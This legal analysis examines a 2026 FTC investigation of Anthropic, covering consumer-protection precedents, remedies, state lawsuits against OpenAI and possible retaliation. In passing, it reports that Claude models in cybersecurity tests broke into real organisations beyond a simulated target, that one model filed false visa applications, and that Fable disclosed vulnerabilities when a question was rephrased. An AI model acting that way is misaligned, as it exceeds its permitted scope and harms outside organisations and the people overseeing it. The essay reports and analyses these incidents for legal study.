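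Real cases are harder to assess. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, but it missed the January break-in, and FTC staff would need to know how many of those runs had a working internet connection. The cost is also debatable. Under *Wyndham*, the relevant cost is the cost to consumers, for example through higher prices or delayed products, so $300,000 that the developer keeps as profit might not count in full.

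The test is hardest to apply to a very small chance of a very large loss. If the example also included a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a break-in that spreads and does $10 billion of damage, the expected harm would rise by $1 million, more than the expected harm from all the ordinary break-ins in the last two rows of the table. If the chance were 1 in a million, it would rise by only $10,000. No developer has the data to tell those two probabilities apart. Even if the higher one were right, a court might decide that harm with a 1 in 10,000 chance is not "likely", however large the expected loss.

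### Ferguson's remarks on developers' liability

Ferguson spoke about hacks by AI agents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, five days before the investigation became public. He rejected the idea that agents break loose with wills of their own, arguing that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He said that when companies had described a system as out of control, audit trails later showed that it had followed instructions. Reuters took him to mean that developers should be liable for hacks that arise from their tests.

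Hennis (2026) points out in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that Ferguson's comments were "remarks at a conference, not a rule". Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, thinks Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates a de facto federal standard for keeping detailed logs. That seems too strong, because a chairman cannot create a legal duty in a speech. Companies may well keep better logs anyway, at least so that they have records to show his staff.

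Existing law supports Ferguson on his main point. Unfairness doesn't require intent, so a developer could not escape liability merely by showing that it never wanted its agent to attack a real company. The hacking laws help him less. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that those laws are poorly suited to AI agents, partly because the main federal statute requires someone to access a computer intentionally. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties want new civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

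A developer isn't automatically liable when a test ends in a hack, because FTC lawyers would still have to prove all three conditions. Ferguson's account of the audit trails only partly fits Anthropic's incidents. The company had told Claude to attack only a simulated target, and it later judged that the models had been reckless. An unfairness case could rest on the developer's own failure to make sure the connection was closed, so it would not need to settle how far the models were following orders.

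His position is consistent with his 2024 dissent in the case of Rytr, an AI writing service whose customers could use it to produce fake reviews. He objected to holding a company responsible for what other people might do with its product, whereas in a cybersecurity test the developer uses the product itself. By the dissent's reasoning, he might be reluctant to blame Anthropic for criminals' misuse of Claude, unless the company knew or had reason to know what they were doing.

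According to Hennis, Ferguson also thought the FTC's power to act against businesses that don't disclose data breaches might extend to AI developers. This is less certain, because the agency has notification rules for some health and financial businesses but no general rule that would obviously cover a developer whose model had broken into someone else's database. Anthropic would also point out that it began contacting the affected organisations three days after it found the July incidents.

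None of this has been tested in court. Forkast noted that federal enforcement had not yet moved from how AI is marketed to how agents behave, so a judge hearing an unfairness case over Anthropic's tests would have to rely mainly on earlier cases involving hotels, laboratories and tractors.

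## What earlier cases decided, and what the FTC could order

The FTC has much more experience with false claims about AI products than with AI agents that break into computers. Few of its cases produced a court ruling, though, because the companies nearly always settled, usually by signing consent orders. These orders bind a company's later conduct without an admission of guilt, and they set no precedent because no judge decides whether the FTC was right. In *Wyndham*, the Third Circuit thought that earlier consent orders had been of little use in telling the hotel group what the law required. Consent orders do show which claims the FTC is willing to challenge and what terms it seeks.

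### Five settled cases

Evolv Technologies sold a walk-through scanner called Express, which it said used AI to detect weapons and ignore harmless items. More than 800 schools had one. The FTC alleged in November 2024 that Express had missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials made the scanner more sensitive after the stabbing, which raised its false alarm rate to 50%. Evolv insisted that Express was not a metal detector, but it could detect only metal, according to a passage of the complaint quoted by the digital-rights group EFF.

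The FTC's second charge against Evolv was about outside testing. Evolv had advertised a sports-security centre's report on Express as the work of "a trusted, fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Ferguson, who was not yet chairman, supported the complaint in full.

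Anthropic's dealings with METR look better than that, because METR was open about the limits of its work. But if an Anthropic salesperson told a customer that METR had independently verified Claude's safety without mentioning those limits, the FTC could bring a similar charge.

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software that it said was free of racial and gender bias. Akin's *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices* adds that the company claimed, without evidence, one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The FTC pointed to government tests in which the software's error rates differed by sex and ethnicity and it did not rank among the top hundred. IntelliVision also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but it used the faces of about 100,000 people.

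Ferguson wrote separately in that case too. He did not think unequal error rates necessarily amount to bias, because "bias" has several meanings. But IntelliVision had not said which meaning it intended, so in his view it needed evidence for every meaning consumers could reasonably give the word. "Safe" is at least as ambiguous as "unbiased", so by the same reasoning, a developer that calls its model safe without explaining the word could need evidence on dangerous advice, theft and loss of control.

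Workado advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent tests on ordinary writing had found an accuracy of 53%, little better than chance. Workado had trained the model only on academic text. Firestone had made a similar mistake when it tested a tyre on one surface and advertised the result for every road. The FTC's present leadership brought the Workado case, as Ferguson was already chairman.

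DoNotPay called its chatbot "the world's first robot lawyer" and said it could replace the legal industry. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's and had not hired lawyers to check it. It was enough to allege that DoNotPay had no evidence that the chatbot's documents were good, so the FTC did not have to show that they were bad.

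Zoom's case was about security rather than AI. From 2016 the company told users it protected their video calls with end-to-end encryption, which means only the participants can unlock them. But Zoom kept keys that could have let it open customers' meetings. It made the claim in guides for healthcare customers, a white paper, a blog post and replies to customers' questions. So Anthropic can't assume the FTC would ignore a false statement just because it appeared in a technical document instead of an advertisement.

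| Company | Settlement announced | Main terms | Sum paid to the FTC |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Zoom | November 2020 | A security programme, with outside assessments every two years | None |
| DoNotPay | September 2024 | Notice to past subscribers; no claims to match a professional without evidence | $193,000 |
| Evolv | November 2024 | No misrepresentations about performance or tests; some schools could cancel contracts | None |
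| IntelliVision | December 2024 | No unsupported claims about accuracy or bias | None |
| Workado | April 2025 | No unsupported claims about accuracy; notice to customers | None |

All five companies made fairly definite claims about a product that customers were using, and the FTC never relied on a mission statement or a prediction about AI. Among Anthropic's statements, the July one that its safeguards "would have blocked" the behaviour in its cybersecurity tests most resembles these claims, and its website slogan resembles them much less. The FTC also chose cases that looked easy to win, mostly against companies with little money for a long fight. Anthropic could afford one, and might persuade a judge to reject arguments that these companies never contested.

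The recent case with the most legal weight is Corpay, in which the Eleventh Circuit ruled for the FTC in January 2026. The fuel-card company contested the FTC's claims in court, so other courts can cite the decision, although it concerned fees and card limits rather than AI.

### Why the FTC withdrew the Rytr order

The FTC has also decided that one of its AI settlements was a mistake. Rytr sold an AI writing service that included a tool for generating reviews and testimonials. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC alleged in 2024 that the tool turned a few words from a user into a convincing review and that its "likely only use" was to deceive shoppers. It also alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr had not posted any of them. JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* explains that the case rested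 partly on a theory of "means and instrumentalities", under which a company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive. Rytr agreed, without admitting liability, to stop offering any service that generates reviews.

The FTC set the order aside on 22 December 2025, concluding that the facts in its complaint did not amount to a violation of Section 5. The legal blog Inside Privacy reports that the agency also found that the order did not benefit consumers and unduly burdened innovation. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had required the FTC to review its existing orders for such burdens, and this was the first one it withdrew under the plan. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the agency's objection to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

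In a 2025 note to clients, *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*, the law firm Parker Poe reads the decision as ruling out cases that rely mainly on speculation about how customers might use a product. If that reading is right, the current FTC is unlikely to sue Anthropic merely because a criminal could use Claude to write malware.

The decision gives Anthropic much less protection for its own statements. When the FTC withdrew the order, it said it would keep pursuing companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin and Dana), and a false claim about a safeguard fits that description.

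Rytr is good evidence of what the commissioners thought in December 2025, but it does not bind a court, and later commissioners could change course again. They also decided it before the break-ins and false visa applications of 2026 came to light, and before the administration took a harder line with AI developers. Still, Anthropic's lawyers would certainly quote it if the FTC proposed an order that restricted what Claude can do.

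### The states' lawsuits over ChatGPT

State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC and sued over statements that a chatbot was safe. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of breaking a Florida law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and of creating a public nuisance. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, summarises the main allegation, which is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice, helped some of them plan killings, and gave instructions to children considering suicide.

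Florida's lawyers first quote OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission", which is about as vague as Anthropic's slogan. They then cite assurances to parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, advertisements in which it helped run a 2,000-acre farm, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". They complain that the advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and they point to a study in which about 45% of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news contained errors. OpenAI has a reasonable answer on reliability, because the study covered several companies' assistants and ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes. The assurances to parents are more dangerous for OpenAI because they concern the safety of particular users.

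Florida also wants Altman held personally liable. Its lawyers allege that he chose which ChatGPT features to release and directed the company's safety policies. Before the lawsuit, state prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

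The first dispute was over which court should hear the case. Florida had relied only on state law and expressly disclaimed any federal claim, but OpenAI had the case moved to federal court, where it was assigned to Judge Aileen Cannon. Breckenridge (2026) reported in July, in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, that the state had asked for the case to be returned to state court. The state succeeded in September, according to Dickerson (2026) in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had deceived anyone.

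On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the injunction would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, from letting minors in Florida use it, and from developing new models without independent safeguards. The state cited the Hugging Face attack and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. It also cited OpenAI's policy statements, arguing that the defendants had publicly endorsed such an injunction and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". A plaintiff could try the same argument against Amodei, who has asked for mandatory testing and described his company's delays as a model for others. But supporting a law for the whole industry doesn't mean agreeing that a court should restrict one company.

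Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a separate case in their own courts, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it prompts teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from confiding in their parents. The cases also cover OpenAI's recent trouble with rogue agents, according to Campbell (2026), in *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

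The attorneys general sued separately so that each could use their own state's consumer fraud law. Nebraska's attorney general told reporters that he wanted a Nebraska jury to decide what harm Nebraskans had suffered (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). The Kansas attorney general called it "foolish" to wait for Congress.

OpenAI has so far answered mainly in public statements. It told Levy that ChatGPT has protections for teenagers, that users under 18 need a parent's permission, and that OpenAI works with outside experts. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". As of early December, there is no known ruling on Florida's request for an injunction or on the merits of any of the nine cases.

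None of these lawsuits names Anthropic. Unlike OpenAI's terms, Anthropic's have long required users of Claude to be adults, so it would be hard to claim that the company misled parents about a product for teenagers. The cases still matter to Anthropic because many state consumer laws resemble Section 5, and Florida's requires judges to give great weight to how the FTC and federal courts interpret the federal act. Lawyers suing Anthropic would cite a Florida decision that "core to our mission" was a factual claim, while Anthropic would cite one that dismissed the phrase as puffery.

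### Remedies for misleading marketing

If the FTC won or settled a deception case against Anthropic, it would most likely order the company not to repeat the claim. An order from the agency's own proceedings normally lasts 20 years. It usually requires the company to keep records of its advertising and evidence, and to report to the FTC on how it is complying. FTC lawyers also usually try to cover related claims, so the company can't reword the old one. Evolv's order, for example, bars it from misrepresenting "testing, or the results of any testing", whatever product feature the test concerned.

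A sensible order might bar Anthropic from saying that a safeguard blocks a particular kind of attack unless it has tested the safeguard against that kind of attack in the product it is describing. Company lawyers could apply this rule before publication, and a judge could tell whether they had. A rule against any misleading statement about AI safety would be harder to follow. Anthropic publishes long reports with many uncertain judgements, and if any sentence could bring a heavy penalty, it might publish less, which would leave customers and researchers worse off.

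The FTC can also make a company tell its customers what happened. In Evolv's case, it also let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The commissioners disagreed about whether they had the power to do this. Melissa Holyoak thought cancelling contracts amounted to rescission, a remedy Congress allows only under a different part of the FTC Act. Ferguson thought the provision was "on the very edge" of the agency's authority but lawful, because it only stopped Evolv from enforcing the contracts in future and did not require it to refund what schools had already paid.

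A similar term could matter to a bank with a long contract for Claude, but it would do little for a monthly subscriber, who can cancel anyway.

### Remedies for weak safeguards

In a case about safeguards, the FTC usually orders the company to change how it works, because a ban on false claims would not fix a badly run test. Zoom had to set up a security programme, review its software updates for security flaws and let an outside assessor inspect the programme every two years. An equivalent order for Anthropic could require it to check the network before each hacking exercise, keep the logs, make the exercise stop automatically if a model reaches the internet, and give an assessor access to the records. These steps are probably specific enough to avoid the problem in *LabMD*.

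The closest AI example is the FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The company had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to look for suspected shoplifters. The system flagged innocent customers, and employees sometimes followed or searched them. The FTC called this unfair, partly because Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. Rite Aid settled and agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years, and to assess the risks of any similar system it used afterwards.

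Rite Aid also had to delete its customers' images and any algorithms it had developed with them. The FTC had imposed the same kind of requirement in 2021 on Everalbum, a photo storage app that had trained facial recognition models on users' pictures after misleading them about how it used the technology. The reasoning is that a company shouldn't keep a benefit it obtained unlawfully. That reasoning could apply to Anthropic if it had trained a model on the chats of people who had refused permission, but no public evidence suggests that it has. A misleading claim about jailbreaks would not justify deleting Claude, because Anthropic did not use the claim to build the model.

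Courts require an FTC order to be reasonably related to the violation. The FTC would therefore have difficulty using a case about one careless test to control when Anthropic can release new models. It could more easily defend a requirement to complete certain tests before release if it proved that Anthropic had repeatedly released products without safeguards it knew customers needed. Anthropic could also agree to more in a settlement than a court would impose.

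### Why a first violation can cost so little

Most of the companies in the table paid nothing, mainly because of a 2021 Supreme Court decision. For decades the FTC had gone straight to federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act and asked judges to order refunds. It sued Scott Tucker, who ran a payday loan business, this way and won $1.27 billion. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the award. Section 13(b) allows a "permanent injunction" against someone who "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The justices reasoned that an injunction governs future conduct and does not return money.

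The wording also excludes violations that took place entirely in the past, as Ferguson reads it. In September Anthropic withdrew its claim that the break-ins were mainly an operational failure, so the FTC might be unable to get an injunction over that statement unless it could show the company was likely to repeat it. The FTC can still use its own administrative proceedings against a practice that has already stopped.

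The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19, but unless the company has broken a specific FTC rule, the agency must first win its administrative case and survive any appeal. It must then prove in federal court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent", which is much harder than proving that a claim was misleading. It must also start the administrative case within three years of the conduct. Anthropic first published its pause commitment in September 2023, so that period has run out for the original publication, but not for any later statement to customers that repeated the commitment.

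Corpay shows how awkward it can be for the FTC to seek refunds. The agency sued the company in 2019 for money and an injunction. After *AMG*, it opened a second, administrative case in 2021 so it could still seek refunds. Nearly five years later, the appeals court ruled on an injunction that included no refunds. DoNotPay's $193,000 came from a settlement, in which a company can agree to pay money that the FTC would otherwise struggle to win.

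The agency generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 either. It can seek civil penalties if the company knowingly breaks a specific FTC rule, or does something it knows the FTC has found unlawful in a contested case against someone else. The FTC usually establishes that knowledge by sending the company a formal notice with copies of the earlier decisions. Consent orders don't count, so the FTC could not rely on its settlements with Evolv or Workado. It could send Anthropic a notice about substantiation based on older contested cases, but the penalties would apply only to what the company did after receiving it.

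A company risks much more once it is under an order. The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, which the FTC set in January 2025 and did not raise in 2026. If a company leaves a forbidden claim on its website, each day can count as a separate violation, so 30 days could cost up to about $1.6 million. If a court instead counted each of 10,000 emails containing the claim as a violation, the maximum would be about $531 million. Judges rarely impose anything near the maximum, but the amounts can still be very large. Facebook paid no penalty when it signed a privacy order in 2012, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for allegedly violating that order.

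State attorneys general have fewer of these difficulties. Florida is seeking damages, restitution, civil penalties and the return of OpenAI's profits in its first case against the company, according to the legal news service State AG Report. Florida law lets a court impose up to $10,000 for each wilful violation without an earlier order. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety on its platforms, Levy reports. That case involved different products and much more evidence of harm than anyone has published about Claude, but it shows why a company might worry more about the states than about the FTC.

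### What Anthropic has told investors

Anthropic warned in its S-1 that the FTC investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Almazora, who describes the legal risks in the filing, gives no dollar estimate. A precise figure would be hard to produce because the company doesn't know whether the FTC will bring a case or on what theory. Anthropic will certainly have to pay lawyers, and its engineers and executives will have to spend time finding documents and preparing testimony. These burdens are likely to be modest for a company of its size.

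Design changes could cost far more. According to Almazora, Anthropic warned investors that pauses like its recent training delay could hold back revenue and let competitors pull ahead. An order that made the company wait for an outside assessor before certain tests could have the same effect, and Anthropic could not choose when to end the wait.

An FTC case might also encourage private lawsuits. Zoom paid the FTC nothing, but in 2021 it agreed to pay $85 million to settle a class action by its users over privacy and security. Anthropic says in its filing that it could face claims for product liability, negligence, consumer protection violations and failure to warn, and that it is unsettled whether the law treats an AI system as a product or a service. The answer could greatly affect how much Anthropic has to pay, because someone injured by a defective product often doesn't have to prove that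 the maker was careless.

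## Whether Anthropic is being singled out

Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that its political positions could lead the government to treat it worse than its rivals. According to Stanciuc, the company wrote that its policy views and its executives' statements had drawn criticism from "influential political figures". It said this might lead to investigations or selective enforcement, and could hurt it in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. Companies list risks in an S-1 partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that the FTC has treated Anthropic unfairly. The company is not known to have accused the agency of that. But by October 2026, it had had two serious disputes with the Trump administration that year.

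### Military use and export controls

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept that term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove it within 180 days.

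The government did much more than end a contract. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin wrote that Trump and Hegseth had also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and had banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. Lin called the record behind these actions "slim". She concluded that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

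The D.C. Circuit disagreed in a parallel case about a designation under a different law. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon had enough evidence to think that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. It also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In November, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) listed the case as ongoing.

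In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) relays reports that Amazon researchers got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities just by rephrasing a question, and that Amazon took the finding to the White House. Anthropic answered that the flaw was minor and that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would give the same information without any workaround. If that is right, the government restricted one company for an ability that several shared. But the complaint came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, rather than from a political opponent.

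Trump has also attacked Amodei personally, mocking him in September as a "perfect little angel". None of this involved the FTC. It shows that senior officials were hostile to Anthropic, but the company would still have to connect that hostility to Ferguson or his staff.

### Two readings of the October demands

The testimony demands are the main reason to suspect that the FTC is treating Anthropic differently. The agency sent them on the day the company pitched its shares to investors, when bad news could do the most damage. Anthropic is also the only recipient the FTC has named. Curi wrote that the administration's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the warning in the S-1.

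Her own article gives reasons to doubt this. The FTC's spokesperson told her that people at other AI companies had also received testimony demands. OpenAI had received a document demand on the same day as Anthropic, of similar length and on the same subjects. OpenAI had agreed terms with the Pentagon within days of Anthropic's refusal, so officials who wanted to punish Anthropic for refusing would have had little reason to investigate OpenAI too, except to make the investigation look fair. The FTC had also announced its plan to compel testimony nearly four weeks before the S-1 became public, and it expected to send demands to more organisations.

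The FTC's decision to name only Anthropic is harder to explain. The agency normally keeps its investigations confidential, yet a spokesperson confirmed Anthropic's name on the day of the company's investor pitch and withheld the others. The spokesperson may have been answering a reporter who already knew about Anthropic. Still, publicity can hurt a company as much as the demand itself, so the FTC could single out a company by naming it publicly, even if it investigates others in the same way.

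Anthropic's incidents gave the FTC an independent reason to ask questions. By mid-October the company had disclosed four break-ins, and one of its models had sent false visa applications to the State Department. An agency looking into runaway AI agents could hardly have ignored that. The incidents explain why the FTC would send demands in October, but not why it began investigating, because it reportedly opened the investigation before Anthropic disclosed any of them.

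Outsiders don't know how many people at each company must testify, or about what. If the FTC called ten Anthropic executives and one engineer from a rival, it would be hard to believe the companies were being treated equally. Even then, Anthropic could not defeat a valid deception case just by showing that rivals had done the same thing. In a 1958 case involving a car-parts maker, the Supreme Court held that the FTC can generally choose which company to pursue first.

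### How far the president controls the FTC

Congress created the FTC in 1914 as an independent agency, and the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. She sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the firing was lawful, overturning a 1935 decision that had protected members of independent agencies, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

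A commissioner who defies the president now risks losing the job. Trump could therefore press the FTC to investigate a company, or to leave one alone, though there is no public evidence that he did either here. The ruling doesn't let him punish a company for its speech, because the First Amendment binds the president as well as the agency.

The FTC also has fewer internal critics than it used to. The law provides for five commissioners, no more than three from one party. At the end of 2025 only Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, remained, and no Democrat appears to have joined them since. Commissioners from the minority party often used to publish dissents explaining what the majority had decided and why they objected, but nobody is in a position to do that in Anthropic's case.

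Ferguson also works more directly for the White House. On 4 October Trump announced that Ferguson and the director of national intelligence would head the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The Force has four leaders and no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Another of its leaders is Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, whose department was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. The FTC sent its first demands ten days after the announcement.

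If the FTC brought an administrative case, the commissioners would act as judges, and Anthropic could ask Ferguson to step aside because of his two jobs. In 1970 the D.C. Circuit threw out an FTC decision because the chairman had given a speech that seemed to prejudge the case. Anthropic could cite the Force's statement of 9 October, which called the use of government systems by Anthropic's models fraudulent. The objection would be much weaker in federal court, where an independent judge would decide the case, and it wouldn't stop Ferguson from investigating.

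### What the White House has told the FTC about AI

The investigation seems to go against the administration's general policy on AI. In the AI Action Plan, which led the FTC to withdraw the Rytr order, the White House told the agency to review investigations begun under President Biden. That instruction does not cover an investigation begun in 2026, but the plan's concern about burdening innovation would apply if the FTC tried to dictate how Anthropic designs its models.

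In December 2025 Trump also signed an executive order that gave Ferguson 90 days to issue a policy statement on how Section 5 applies to AI models. The order mainly targeted the states, and it required the statement to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. No FTC policy statement is known to set out when a developer's safety claims are deceptive, so the 1983 statement on deception and the 1984 statement on substantiation are still the best guides. A new statement would not bind a court.

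Anthropic is not the only target, which weakens the argument that an administration so reluctant to burden AI companies must have had a political reason to go after it. The administration's policy of avoiding such burdens also never protected deception, as the FTC made clear when it withdrew the Rytr order. A simpler explanation is that the administration became more worried about AI agents after the incidents of 2026 and used the law it already had.

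### *Media Matters* and the law on retaliation

An investigation can be illegal if the government started it to punish someone's speech, even when the agency has authority over the subject. The closest recent example also involves Ferguson. In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the media, reported that companies' advertisements had appeared next to antisemitic posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. X sued Media Matters. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri sent the group civil investigative demands, which federal courts blocked as probable retaliation. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters its own demand, as part of an investigation into whether advertisers had illegally colluded in boycotts.

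Media Matters sued without waiting for the FTC to enforce the demand. In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan temporarily blocked it, finding "a straightforward First Amendment violation", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025). The FTC appealed and asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend her order in the meantime. A panel refused, 2–1. In the D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the majority relied on a combination of facts:

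- The demand followed two years of lawsuits and investigations over the same article.
- It covered the group's editorial methods and much else, and the FTC had left out the description of the suspected violation that the law requires.
- While seeking the chairmanship, Ferguson had promised to stand up to "the radical left" and investigate advertiser boycotts.
- He had then hired three people who had publicly attacked Media Matters.

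The majority called these facts unusual and warned that Media Matters still faced "daunting legal hurdles". Judge Justin Walker, who dissented, noted that the article was a year and a half old and didn't mention the FTC. The agency had sent 16 other demands in the same investigation, and in his view the record contained no earlier statement about Media Matters by anyone who made decisions at the FTC.

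The case ended without a final ruling. ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026) records that another panel heard the appeal on 13 April 2026. Three days later, the FTC withdrew its demand, telling the court that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. On 4 May the court dismissed the appeal and Media Matters dropped its suit. Media Matters says the FTC agreed never to send it a substantially similar demand. Other judges may find the 2025 rulings persuasive, but no appeals court decided whether the FTC had actually retaliated.

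In Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Federal Trade Commission Agrees To Permanently End Administrative Investigation of Nonprofit* (2026), a lawyer at a conservative advocacy group welcomed the outcome but called it "almost unheard of" for a court to block a demand before the agency tries to enforce it. He also noted that the Supreme Court unanimously recognised in April that a subpoena can itself harm free speech, which may make such challenges somewhat easier.

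### What Anthropic would have to prove

Both sides in *Media Matters* accepted the same three-part test. Under that test, Anthropic would have to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the FTC's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech caused the response.

Anthropic's lobbying and most of Amodei's policy essays would easily pass the first part of the test, but misleading advertising would not. The company would need to show that the agency was reacting to Anthropic's politics rather than its marketing, which is hard when the same essay contains both a policy proposal and a claim about the company's precautions.

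Deterrence could also be hard for Anthropic to show. Media Matters produced sworn statements that it had held back from some reporting and that partners had stopped working with it. Anthropic, by contrast, told investors that it expected to continue its political advocacy, and Amodei published another long policy essay a month after the testimony demands. This would not necessarily defeat the claim, because the test is whether the demands would deter an ordinary speaker, not an unusually determined one. But the D.C. Circuit let Media Matters sue early because the demand was already suppressing its speech. Without similar evidence, Anthropic might have to wait to sue until the FTC asked a court to enforce the demands.

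Causation would probably be the hardest part of a retaliation claim for Anthropic to prove. Courts presume that officials act in good faith, and even if Anthropic proved a retaliatory motive, the FTC could win by showing that it would have sent the same demands anyway. The FTC did not make that argument when it asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the *Media Matters* order. In Anthropic's case, it could start by citing the break-ins as a reason for its demands.

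| | Media Matters | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Speech that might have provoked the FTC | An article about X | Policy statements, and its public dispute with the Pentagon |
| Ferguson's remarks | Hostile to "the radical left" and advertiser boycotts | Critical of AI companies that seek a regulatory moat |
| Hostility from other officials | State attorneys general and a White House aide | Trump and Hegseth |
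| Did the FTC describe the suspected violation? | Not in the original demand | Unknown |
| Possible independent reason | Suspected collusion over boycotts | Break-ins and false visa applications |
| Other recipients | 16 | OpenAI, and people at other AI companies |

Anthropic has some useful evidence. Ferguson's remark about a regulatory moat was a complaint about lobbying, although it concerned the industry in general. Anthropic could also argue that Trump's hostility matters more after *Slaughter* because he can fire the people who run the agency. Lin's finding could serve as evidence of a wider campaign, as the rulings against Texas and Missouri did for Media Matters. The FTC would cite the D.C. Circuit's decision for the Pentagon in reply. An email in which a White House aide asked the FTC to act before the share sale would be far stronger evidence, but no such email is publicly known.

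Anthropic is not known to have challenged the demands. Cooperating now wouldn't necessarily stop it from objecting later. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news outlets, gave the FTC more than 41,000 pages in response to a demand in the boycott investigation. It then petitioned the agency to cancel the rest of the demand, and sued. The FTC withdrew that demand too, but the lawsuit continued. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeals judges questioned the company's lawyer about what harm the investigation and a related merger settlement had caused.

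### Political motive and deceptive claims

Whether the FTC had a political motive is a separate question from whether Anthropic deceived consumers, because the deception test doesn't depend on why the FTC opened its investigation. If a police officer stops a driver because he dislikes her bumper sticker, the stop may be improper, but his dislike doesn't change how fast she was driving. Proof that Ferguson wanted to punish Amodei would not make Anthropic's July claim about its safeguards accurate, and proof that he acted purely to protect consumers would not turn the company's slogan into a factual promise.

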